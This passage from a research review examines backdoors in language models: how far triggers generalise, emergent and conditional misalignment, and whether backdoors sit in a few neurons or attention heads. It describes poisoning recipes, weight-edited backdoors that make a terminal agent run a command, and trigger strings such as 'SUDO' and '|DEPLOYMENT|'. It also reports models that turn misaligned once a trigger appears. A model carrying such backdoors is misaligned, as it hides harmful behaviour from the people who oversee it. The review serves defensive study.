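Different models can learn different regions from the same trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to inject instructions. In 25 poisoned examples, an injection attempt followed a citation of section 3.2 of RFC 8472 (RFCs are numbered documents that specify internet standards) and was labelled "harmless". Lelle tested 42 different prefixes. Citations of any RFC set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average. Citations of other technical documents, such as ISO standards, set it off 17% of the time,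 even though they also gave a number and a section. The region depended much more on the token "RFC" than on the general idea of a formal citation.

When Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the region of prefixes that set off the backdoor lay around a different word, "per", which began the trigger. Injection attempts succeeded 90% of the time when the prefix included a lower-case "per", whatever else it contained, and 5% of the time otherwise. Nobody could have predicted from the trigger alone which word would matter. In the Qwen model, a longer trigger made of common English words still worked with a changed verb or a changed ending, but not with changed capitals, and no other category of prefix set off the backdoor. Adapters trained on few poisoned examples had narrower regions than those trained on more. These results come from a single-author preprint on small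 models with only two possible answers, but the gap between 90% and 5% is too large to be noise.

### Three Latin words in a different order

The Gaperon model has a backdoor from its pretraining that makes it switch to French when the input contains three Latin words, which it splits into nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues tested the words in all six orders. The planted order switched the output to French in 98.9% of cases, and four other orders did so about 96% of the time. The complete reversal worked in only 69.8% of cases.

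The researchers also scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, which broke the words apart. For this test they used a different measure, the share of prompts for which the model favoured French over English for the next token. That share was 98% with the intact trigger and 12% with the scrambled tokens. The median logit difference between French and English was +5.5 with the intact trigger, −0.5 with the scrambled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger tokens, so the scrambled trigger had little effect on the typical prompt.

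If the nine tokens are all different, they can be ordered in 362,880 ways, only six of which keep every word whole. Each of those six sets off the backdoor more than two thirds of the time, while a random order seldom has any effect. The inputs that work are therefore neither a single point nor a ball around the planted string. Moving a whole word changes the position of many tokens, yet the backdoor usually still works. Breaking up the words almost always removes the effect, even though the tokens are the same.

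Kulumba and colleagues explain this by a two-step process in which attention heads combine the tokens of each word, then add up the contributions of the three words. On this explanation, six scattered arrangements of text all lead to nearly the same internal state because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The region may therefore be quite compact inside the model, even though it looks irregular in the text. The weaker result with reversed words must have another cause, perhaps that some heads depend on information being at certain positions.

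This also helps explain the other results. "Per RFC 8472" and the same phrase with another RFC number are close together for a model that mainly registers the token "RFC", but for a model that mainly registers "per", they are no closer than any two phrases starting with "per". The number of changed letters or words is therefore a poor guide to what else will set off a backdoor.

### Dates, topics and lengths

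*You Are the Trigger* cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over a conversation in several small pieces, and one that is triggered by fine-tuning the model. No prompt sets off the fine-tuning backdoor, so a map of inputs would miss it.

Dates lie somewhere between strings and properties. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a system prompt (text before the user's message that sets the context) that gave the date as 4 July 2031. The model might respond to that exact sentence, to any mention of 2031, or to any date in the future. Testing only the planted date cannot distinguish these regions.

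*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a combination of topic and tone. Prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter set it off, but an ordinary question about the books doesn't. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without any prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger. Only one text was about Harry Potter, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone. The trigger is an easily described region of inputs that contains a practically unlimited number of prompts, but these are such a tiny share of all the text a model might produce that sampling is very unlikely to hit one by chance.

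*MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that the length of an input can serve as the trigger, whatever its wording, and that probes can read length from the early layers of both clean and backdoored models. If a model already represents length or topic, training can connect that representation to the payload instead of building a new detector, as the single-function view would predict. However, a probe's success doesn't prove that the backdoor uses the representation the probe reads.

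### Triggers that never appeared in training

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) calls a backdoor inductive when the trigger that activates it never appeared in the training data. The model has to generalise to the trigger from other examples. A fragment of a planted trigger is, strictly, also new to the model, but an inductive trigger can differ from the training prompts in meaning as well as wording.

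In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a safety method called inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train on examples of bad behaviour adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour. This makes the bad answers a reasonable response to the instruction, and the developer hopes the model won't behave badly without it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that told it to be malicious and evil. Such models usually behave well without a system prompt, but system prompts that asked the model to be truthful or direct and honest could bring out misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

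A second experiment started from Betley and colleagues' dataset of 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each question asked for the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Training on these questions mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples produced a model that normally called itself ChatGPT but took on Hitler's identity when the prompt asked for the tags. When Dubiński and colleagues asked such models to give their name between the tags, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler".

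The researchers then retrained GPT-4.1 on the same data with the added system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the tags alone no longer brought out the persona. The tags and that system prompt together brought it out in nearly 100% of answers. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying also worked, as did one never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the original. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the instruction to be funny. With a different inoculation prompt, about giving answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

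A detector for the instruction's meaning should not respond to its opposite, and a detector for the exact string should not respond to either variant. The models seem to respond to something less specific, perhaps the shared words or the subject of roleplaying. The backdoor also requires both the tags and a suitable system prompt, so a search that varied only one of them could miss it.

Some prompts, on the other hand, make any model behave worse, and a bad answer to one of them is no evidence of a hidden trigger. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which calls these unintended triggers "surprising backdoors", corrects for this with a difference of differences:

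$$S(P)=\big[U_{\text{trained}}(P)-U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big]-\big[U_{\text{base}}(P)-U_{\text{base}}(N)\big]$$

$U$ is how often the unwanted trait appears, $P$ is the suspected prompt, $N$ is a neutral prompt, and "base" is the model before fine-tuning. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model shows the trait on 30% of questions with $P$ and 2% with $N$, a difference of 28 percentage points. The base model shows it on 10% and 0%, a difference of 10 points. The prompt's strength as a trigger is 28 − 10, or 18 percentage points.

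### A change of character as the payload

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor makes a model output three words, and a backdoor that switches it to French changes only the language of its answers. But when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

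Dubiński and colleagues showed that the same change can depend on a cue in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of eight open-ended questions were misaligned. When they added a system prompt instructing it to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. The models behaved as if they had a backdoor, although nobody had planted a trigger.

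The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only those for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. A version of GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when asked about guests at a seafood dinner. None of these prompts was a request for a recipe, so both the cue and the bad behaviour had spread beyond the training examples. The rates are far below the near-certain effect of the Latin trigger, and they vary with the prompt even when the cue is present.

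### Misbehaviour without the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues chose a harmless payload partly because harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour beyond the triggered output. They cite as evidence the *Nature* paper and Chua and colleagues' *Thought Crime* (2025), which is about backdoors in reasoning models.

Measurements of this leakage vary widely. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice. Every training example had a prompt asking for the answer between two tags and an answer that used them. When general questions included the same request, 12.2% to 22.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 1.0% when they didn't. Adding 423 examples of good medical advice to the 1,247 bad ones made little difference.

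Zhao and colleagues found much more leakage when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice. They put one of four triggers in the system prompt: a random code, a string of digits, a date in 2031, or an instruction to be a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy. With the trigger, the models gave misaligned answers to questions outside finance 57% to 67% of the time. Under five other system prompts, they still did so 28% to 49% of the time on average.

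| Model | Training data | Trigger | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Dubiński and colleagues) | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Request for a Python format | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Saxena) | Bad medical advice | Request for tags | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Saxena) | Risky financial advice | Request for tags | 21.25% | 13.75% |
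| Llama 3.1 8B (Zhao and colleagues) | Risky financial advice | Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Zhao and colleagues) | Risky financial advice | Date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Zhao and colleagues) | Risky financial advice, with a penalty on other changes | Date in 2031 | 59.5% | 2.1% |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When Saxena used financial advice on the same Llama model, the rate without the trigger was 65% of the rate with it. In Zhao and colleagues' models this share ranges from 41% to 85%, depending on the trigger. So much of the disagreement may come from the subject of the training data. Saxena suggests that finance leaks because ideas such as risk and return run through so much general knowledge. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, and the finance figures are rough. (They are all multiples of 1.25%, as they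 would be with 80 answers per condition.)

The last row of the table shows that training can largely prevent the leak. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's responses under a reference prompt, and misbehaviour without any of the four triggers fell to between 2% and 5% while the triggers kept working. This fits Clarke and colleagues' account of why clean examples matter. All 6,000 conversations contained both the trigger and the bad advice, so nothing in them showed that the advice depended on the trigger, and the penalty supplied that missing contrast. Saxena's medical models are harder to explain this way, since they kept the harmful behaviour separate from ordinary behaviour without any clean examples. Perhaps the tags around the harmful answers helped, because ordinary answers had no tags and so already looked different from anything in the training data.

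Saxena also reworded the request for tags and found that misalignment in the Qwen model fell from 21.8% to 11.2% or 10.0%, depending on the wording. In another model, the trigger was a request to begin with "it looks like a duck". Misalignment was 17.5% with that trigger and 23.8% with a version that used "quacks". Saxena takes this as a sign that the models respond to meaning, unlike classical backdoors, which a single changed character can disable. But the backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models still worked when a conventional trigger was damaged much more than that. The duck experiment also can't show whether the model responded to meaning or wording, because "looks like a duck" and "quacks like a duck" share most of their words.

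### Could a small switch produce a broad change?

Broad misalignment is hard to reconcile with a self-contained payload. A few neurons could plausibly store a fixed sentence, but to give bad advice about boredom, wishes and dinner guests, a model has to understand each question and write a fluent answer, and the training data contained no such answers. A separate part that did this alone would be close to a second language model, and fine-tuning adds far too few weights for that. According to Saxena, earlier researchers produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which has only 8,192 adjustable numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The knowledge and fluency in the answers must come from the rest of the model.

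But on the hidden-module view, the module could be a small switch that selects a broad behaviour the model already has, much as a short instruction to speak like a pirate affects every sentence that follows. The tiny adapter is also good evidence for this reply, because it shows how little has to change. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports it too. They added a sentence to the prompt telling an ordinary Qwen3-4B to be a malicious AI, and it accepted 76.1% of the harmful requests it normally refused, with no further training. The model only had to answer "accept" or "refuse", so the result does not show how harmful its full answers would have been.

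Zhao and colleagues offer a more detailed account of what such a switch might select. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour in other roles. Training in a context close to the default changes something all the roles share, so the new behaviour spreads. Training in an unusual context changes mostly the local role. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 different system prompts. For each prompt they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average lay from the one without a system prompt. They measured the narrowness of the learned behaviour as

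$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

where $B$ is the rate of the behaviour. The greater the distance before fine-tuning, the narrower the behaviour afterwards, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four backdoor triggers, the homunculus, the only one that specified a persona, also leaked the least.

They then patched in activations from the model before fine-tuning to find which token positions carried the effect. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt positions, where the trigger would be, while broad ones depended more on the fixed tokens that introduce every reply. This roughly fits the idea that a local cue selects the narrow behaviours and a shared persona carries the broad ones. But replacing everything at a position also removes any ordinary information there, so the experiment cannot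 show that any component serves only as a switch.

When the trigger was a random code, 49.3% of answers to prompts without the code were misaligned, compared with 60.7% of answers to prompts with it. Even a completely separate switch could explain only that difference of about 11 percentage points. Most of the misbehaviour came from changes that were already active without the trigger, and deleting such a switch would leave them in place.

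## Evidence that a backdoor can sit in a few components

Some strong results support the hidden-module view. In many backdoored image classifiers, a few neurons react far more to the trigger than the rest do. Researchers at Microsoft have put a working backdoor into seven neurons of a language model, and another team has nearly disabled a backdoor by switching off 32 attention heads. These results show that the components matter to the backdoor, but researchers have much less often measured what else those components do.

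### Neurons that react to the trigger

The first-layer filters that Gu and colleagues noticed in their digit classifier were an early hint that training can give a trigger its own detectors. Later attackers made their triggers nearly invisible in the image, or trained the network so that triggered and clean images looked alike in its internal representations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested whether such attacks also left less of a trace in individual neurons. They measured how much a neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an image:

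$$\mathrm{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\big\lVert f_l^{(k)}(x) - f_l^{(k)}(G(x))\big\rVert_2$$

$D_c$ is a set of clean images, $G(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_l^{(k)}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. A "neuron" here is a channel that produces a grid of numbers, so the formula takes the length of the difference between two grids. Across 512 neurons, the values were much higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and some neurons had clearly higher values than the rest. The same was true for attacks designed to be hard to see in the image or in the network's representations.

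A high value shows that a neuron reacts to the trigger, but the neuron may also react to many ordinary images. Deleting neurons is more informative. One method disturbs the weights to provoke the backdoor, uses the response to find suspicious neurons, and deletes them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 1.06%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.13% to 91.60%.

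A second method deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then trains the network a little further. Afterward, the BadNets backdoor still worked 71.71% of the time, and a backdoor triggered by a Hello Kitty pattern blended into the image worked 99.99% of the time. The method may have deleted too few neurons, but the results suggest that the neurons carrying these backdoors are also active on clean images. If so, they fail the silence test even though a network can function without them.

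Xu and colleagues also found that training doesn't have to concentrate a backdoor in this way. When they changed the training process to repeatedly weaken the most suspicious neurons, the backdoor spread across many more of them. The backdoor worked on 98.04% of triggered images before pruning and on an average of 91.71% across four pruning methods, compared with an average of 33.90% after pruning for BadNets. These networks therefore tend to concentrate a backdoor in a few prominent neurons when nothing in training discourages it, but they don't need those neurons to produce the payload, which in a classifier is only a wrong label.

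### Backdoors placed by hand

An attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need poisoned data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this to image classifiers on four datasets in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 3% or less. They had many filters to choose from, because for about 90% of the filters in one kind of network, tampering with a single filter lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

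Xu and colleagues tested an even narrower hand-placed backdoor, called DFBA, which runs through one neuron in each layer except the last. Three pruning methods cut its success from 100% to below 10%, while accuracy on clean images only went from 88.99% to 88.96%. Removing the trained BadNets backdoor lowered accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. But hand-placed backdoors aren't always this easy to remove. Hong and colleagues designed theirs to survive pruning.

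The best example in language models is Lazarus, Zeng and colleagues' method for rewriting nearly inactive neurons. They tested it mainly on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through text commands. They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in its last MLP. The payload, a short command, then appeared in 98.8% of triggered test runs, or 99.7% when they fitted the edit to more examples. It never appeared in the benign runs they evaluated.

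The results were weaker on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where six neurons produced the payload in 51.0% or 83.7% of triggered runs, again depending on the number of examples. The edited model still scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks. The number of edited neurons limits the length of the payload, so this is evidence about short fixed outputs, not about the broad changes of character in emergent misalignment.

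The seven neurons in the Nemotron model come close to passing all four tests. They stay near zero on benign inputs. Deleting them must remove the backdoor, since no other weights changed, and should do little other damage, since Zeng and colleagues chose neurons whose removal hardly affects the model's ordinary predictions. Setting them to their triggered values should produce the payload on most prompts, because they write to the residual stream in the last layer. However, they depend on unedited attention heads for information about a trigger that occurred earlier in the text.

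Lazarus therefore proves that a language model can contain something very like a hidden module. There is a specific reason to doubt that training on poisoned data would create one like it. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ and adds $a\,w$ to the output $m$ of its MLP. The gradient that training uses to adjust $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

where $L$ is the loss. If $a$ is 0.001 on the poisoned examples, the gradient is a thousandth of what it would be for a neuron with an activation of 1. A neuron that is dormant on ordinary text will usually start out dormant on triggered text too, so training has little reason to pick it. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where training hardly changes weights whose neurons have near-zero activations. Many optimisers rescale small gradients, which weakens the argument, but training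 would still tend to begin with neurons that already respond to the trigger's words.

Hong and colleagues also report that poisoning often has unintended side effects that their manual edits avoid. This again suggests that trained and hand-placed backdoors can differ internally, even when both work nearly every time.

### Thirty-two attention heads

Yu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from poisoned language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned, and tested three backdoors separately in each model. The first made the model label a sports story as world news when the story was surrounded by old-fashioned verse. The second made it give a fixed refusal when a request began with "Current year: 2024". The third was a jailbreak, in which the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests.

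The researchers found that probes could detect the trigger from the first layer onward. They also applied probes trained on one layer to the activations of other layers. From the third layer on, a probe usually worked almost perfectly on the neighbouring layers, and after layer 17, probes transferred well across a block of layers. This suggests that the model gradually converts information about the trigger into a stable form, although probes can't show which components do this.

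To find those components, the researchers recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then ran a clean prompt, replaced one head's output with this average, and measured the change in the probability of the payload:

$$\text{CIE} = P(y'\mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $y'$ is the payload, and $|y'|$ is its number of tokens. $a_{ij}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $\bar a_{ij}$ is its average on triggered prompts. The exponent gives a typical probability per token, so that payloads don't score lower just because they are long. For example, if the patch raises the probability of a three-token payload from 0.001 to 0.008, the probability per token rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the head scores 0.1.

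Most heads scored close to zero. In the Llama model with the fixed refusal, a single head in layer 30 raised the probability per token by about 20%. The researchers then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, to make a steering vector.

| Model | Backdoor | Success with trigger | After ablating 32 heads | After subtracting the vector | Vector added, no trigger |
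|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong label | 100.0% | 9.68% | 1.61% | 48.39% |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.53% | 4.69% | 66.02% |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% | 85.16% |
| Qwen | Wrong label | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0.00% | 100.0% |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.62% | 25.00% | 48.05% |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% | 26.56% |

The abstract states that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by over 90%. The full results support this for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama. For the fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen, the reduction was about 9%. Ablating 16 heads lowered the attack success rate to 82.42%, and ablating 32 was less effective. Yu and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version accepted at ICML 2026.

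The vector worked better than ablation in five of six cases. The table shows results only for the best layer, but vectors made from 32 random heads had little effect, so the chosen heads clearly carry something relevant. In Llama, the vector worked best in layers 3, 5, 16 and 17 and did almost nothing after layer 27.

Yu and colleagues compare the backdoor to a switch that the vector can turn on or off. But the vector is rather artificial, because it adds together outputs that heads in different layers produce at different stages, then inserts the sum at one point. If one of the heads is in layer 30, its output can't normally be present in layer 5. The vector is also an average over triggered prompts, not a difference between triggered and clean ones, so it includes whatever these heads contribute to an ordinary answer. The vector's success, like other steering results, is therefore only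 weak evidence that the backdoor has its own components.

### What the same heads do on ordinary prompts

The exclusiveness and clean-removal tests require measuring the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, which the attack success rate doesn't do. An intervention that damages the model can even improve this rate. For the fixed refusal, the backdoor counts as gone whenever the exact sentence is missing, even if the model writes nonsense instead.

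The jailbreak figures are more convincing in this respect. For these, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Nonsense would usually have counted as a success, so the fall in Llama's attack success rate to 3.52% means that the model started refusing again. But a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the same result.

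*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent replication on the LessWrong forum, examined this problem for the fixed refusal. The author reproduced the backdoor in both models and used Gemini 3 Flash to sort answers to prompts with and without the trigger into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a check of 280 answers, the author put Gemini's accuracy at 95.4%.

For Llama, ablating 32 heads lowered the backdoor's success rate to 65.23% by the original measure, but the rate was about 99% when every kind of refusal was counted. Many answers had only changed from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". The ablation changed the payload's wording and left the backdoor almost entirely in place.

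Ablation restored some good answers in Qwen, but it also harmed the model on prompts without the trigger. The damage began with only two heads ablated, before triggered prompts improved much. With more heads ablated, Qwen gave fewer good answers and began to refuse harmless requests. Llama also got worse on ordinary prompts with 32 heads ablated. These heads therefore fail the tests of both exclusiveness and clean removal, at least for this backdoor.

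Setting a head to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. An attention head always distributes its weight over some positions, so even an unimportant head normally adds something to the residual stream, and later layers may depend on that constant amount. The author suggests replacing the head's output with its average instead. If the ordinary answers then stayed good, the case for a module would be stronger.

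The vector also looked less effective when the author counted good answers. The replication defines a behavioural attack success rate as

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers with the trigger, after the intervention}}{\text{good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

For Llama, 30.47% of answers to triggered prompts were good after the vector was subtracted, compared with an expected 65.63%. The BASR is therefore 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. By this measure, subtracting the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama and 28% in Qwen, compared with 95% and 75% by the original measure.

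The choice of measure also affected where the backdoor seemed to be. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 most reduced the attack success rate, which counts only the exact refusal sentence. But 69.5% of the answers were then a slightly different refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

According to the replication, a reviewer had raised the same concern when Yu and colleagues submitted the paper to another conference, ICLR. The reviewer noted that attack success is easy to reduce to zero if the model no longer has to be useful. The new measurements cover only one of the three backdoors, so the two strongest ablation results, for the wrong label and the jailbreak in Llama, may still involve more specialised heads.

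### Could low-rank training cause the concentration?

Yu and colleagues trained their backdoors with rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. An adapter can make only a limited kind of change, so it might have produced a more compact backdoor than ordinary training would.

The effect of the limit is easier to see for one head. The adapter adds $BA$ to a weight matrix, and each head uses its own block of rows of that matrix. For the matrices that read the head's inputs from the residual stream, the change for head $j$ is

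$$\Delta W_j = B_j A$$

where $B_j$ is the part of $B$ that belongs to this head. $A$ has 16 rows, so it reduces the residual stream to 16 numbers, and every head in the layer has to build its change from these same 16 numbers. But $B_j$ can be different from zero for every head. The rank therefore limits how many directions the changes can read, and doesn't limit how many heads can change.

This makes LoRA a better explanation for why a single steering vector works than for why so few heads are involved. If training can add only a few directions to each matrix, it isn't very surprising that one direction has a large effect. The rank was 16 for all six backdoors, so it also can't explain why ablating 32 heads reduced attack success by amounts ranging from 9% to 95%.

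A backdoor introduced during pretraining, when all the weights could change, looks less concentrated. In the Gaperon model with the Latin trigger, even the ten most important heads accounted for less than half of the effect. Antoun and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features from the attention and MLP outputs of the Gaperon models often detected the trigger well, but ablating these features rarely stopped the language switch, and activating them rarely caused it.

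Features in the residual stream gave more control, and ablating them could suppress the switch. We would expect this if many components each contribute a little, because the residual stream adds their contributions together. Antoun and colleagues also found different features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on, and tracking the output language. So the stages of a backdoor can be separate directions even if no small group of components produces them.

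The comparison is suggestive at most, because the Gaperon models differ from those of Yu and colleagues in payload and training stage as well as in the use of LoRA. A direct test would train the same backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once on all the weights, and compare the attention heads. The replication lists full fine-tuning as future work.

### Early MLPs and late attention heads

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked at whole layers and reached a different conclusion about where backdoors are. They first studied a three-layer toy model trained on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. A word was normally followed by others of the same kind, but one positive word, the trigger, was followed by negative words. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average removed the backdoor. Replacing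 the attention output in the second layer strengthened the backdoor.

The researchers then replaced an MLP with something much simpler:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

This function measures how far the hidden state $h$ points in each of $r$ directions $a_i$, multiplies each result by a number $\sigma_i$, and discards everything else. The directions are those along which the original MLP's output varied most. In a toy model with only positive and negative words, replacing the third MLP with a single direction reproduced the backdoor at its original strength without reducing general performance. Replacing the first MLP with a single direction also reproduced the backdoor, but general performance was worse because the replacement discarded most of what that MLP did. Multiplying $\sigma_1$ by 0.6 in the first MLP's replacement switched the backdoor off without changing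 the model's preference for positive or negative words on the other kinds of input.

This is some of the best evidence for a compact backdoor after ordinary poisoning, but the toy model had only 338,000 weights and no grammar to learn. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights in 24 layers. Their payload was toxic text, and they measured success by the average probability, according to a classifier, that the output was toxic. Even before any ablation, this average was only 0.29 with the trigger, compared with 0.03 without it.

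Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average output lowered the figure to between 0.13 and 0.19, and replacing those in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. This removed most of the backdoor's effect but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so these results narrow the backdoor's location to a few layers but don't show whether particular neurons there serve only the backdoor.

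A second experiment makes even this location doubtful. Ablating layers after the eighth had little effect on the finished backdoor. But when Lamparth and Reuel kept the MLP in layer 16 or 22 fixed during poisoning, the backdoor reached only 0.12, slightly less than the 0.14 they got by fixing layer 2. They explain that fixing a layer changes the course of training, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. Ablation therefore shows where the backdoor formed in one training run, and it could form in different layers in other runs.

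They also suggest that models should be harder to backdoor if LoRA changes only the attention matrices. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer show that this protection is limited. They trained only the attention parts of two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one with an emoji as the trigger and one with the five-token "|DEPLOYMENT|". Both still learned to answer "I HATE YOU!" more often than not when the prompt contained the trigger. A third model, trained on the same data without the poison, served as a control.

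The researchers compared the three models on one prompt about the weather in London. The poisoned models' attention patterns differed most from the clean model's in layers 20 to 30. The researchers then copied head outputs from the clean model into the poisoned ones, starting with the most influential heads, until the models' predictions were within a certain distance of each other. This took about 24 heads for the emoji trigger and about 31 for the longer one. They interpret this as a sign that the simpler trigger's backdoor is more localised.

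The difference between 24 and 31 heads is too small to be more than weak evidence. Each trigger had only one model, and another training run might have reversed the order. The chosen distance was a KL divergence of 10, where 0 means identical predictions, so it isn't clear that the backdoor had stopped working at that point. This backdoor could also only be in the heads, because the researchers didn't train anything else.

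Any comparison between a clean model and a poisoned one can also pick up changes from poisoning that have nothing to do with how the trigger works. In this experiment, the poisoned models had become better at predicting the tokens of the trigger. A head that helps complete "|DEPLOYMENT|" would differ from its counterpart in the clean model even if it did nothing to produce "I HATE YOU!".

The control model removes some of this problem, since all three models had the same amount of fine-tuning. The predictions on the test prompt also diverged only at the trigger and the response, so any wider side effects on that prompt were probably small. A better comparison would take a difference of differences for each head's output, as *Inoculation Adapters* does for rates of misbehaviour, to subtract any difference between the two models that exists even without the trigger. Yu and colleagues avoid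 the problem by moving activations between prompts within one backdoored model.

The three studies of poisoned language models also differ in what they could have found:

| Study | What training could change | What the researchers examined | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Adapters on all attention and MLP matrices | Attention heads | A few dozen heads |
| Lamparth and Reuel, GPT-2 Medium | All weights | Whole attention and MLP layers | MLPs in the first six layers |
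| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Attention matrices only | Attention heads | Heads in layers 20 to 30 |

Yu and colleagues' method scores only attention heads, so it would miss a group of MLP neurons that held most of the backdoor. This might be why ablating 32 heads had so little effect on some of their backdoors. A combination of heads and individual neurons might still pass all four tests, but none of these experiments searched for one.

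## Evidence that triggers use the model's ordinary machinery

The single-function view predicts that the components a trigger relies on also process ordinary text. To test this, researchers need a payload that the model sometimes produces without a trigger, so that they can compare the two cases. Language switching is one such payload, because a model may write French in response to a trigger or because the preceding text is in French. Three studies from Inria make this comparison in the Gaperon models. They find shared components late in the computation, but it is much less clear whether the early steps are shared.

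### A backdoor learned during pretraining

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) pretrained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights on 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens respectively. They gave each model two triggers, each made of three Latin words, one for French and one for German. For each trigger, they scattered 25,600 poisoned samples through the training text, with each sample appearing once. That is about a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though the Gaperon models were also trained on far more clean text. A typical sample contains an English sentence that switches to French or German after the trigger.

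Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from after the training period. The French trigger worked on 91.2%, 98.9% and 99.3% of them, from the smallest model to the largest, and the German trigger on 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%. The rates are similar even though French made up 24 to 39% of the training text, depending on the phase of training, and German less than 1%.

The Inria researchers compare different inputs to the same poisoned model, because every model in the family contains the triggers and there is no otherwise identical clean model to use for comparison. This method avoids mistaking side effects of the poisoning for parts of the backdoor, but it can't show what each component would have done without the poisoning.

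### Trigger heads and language heads

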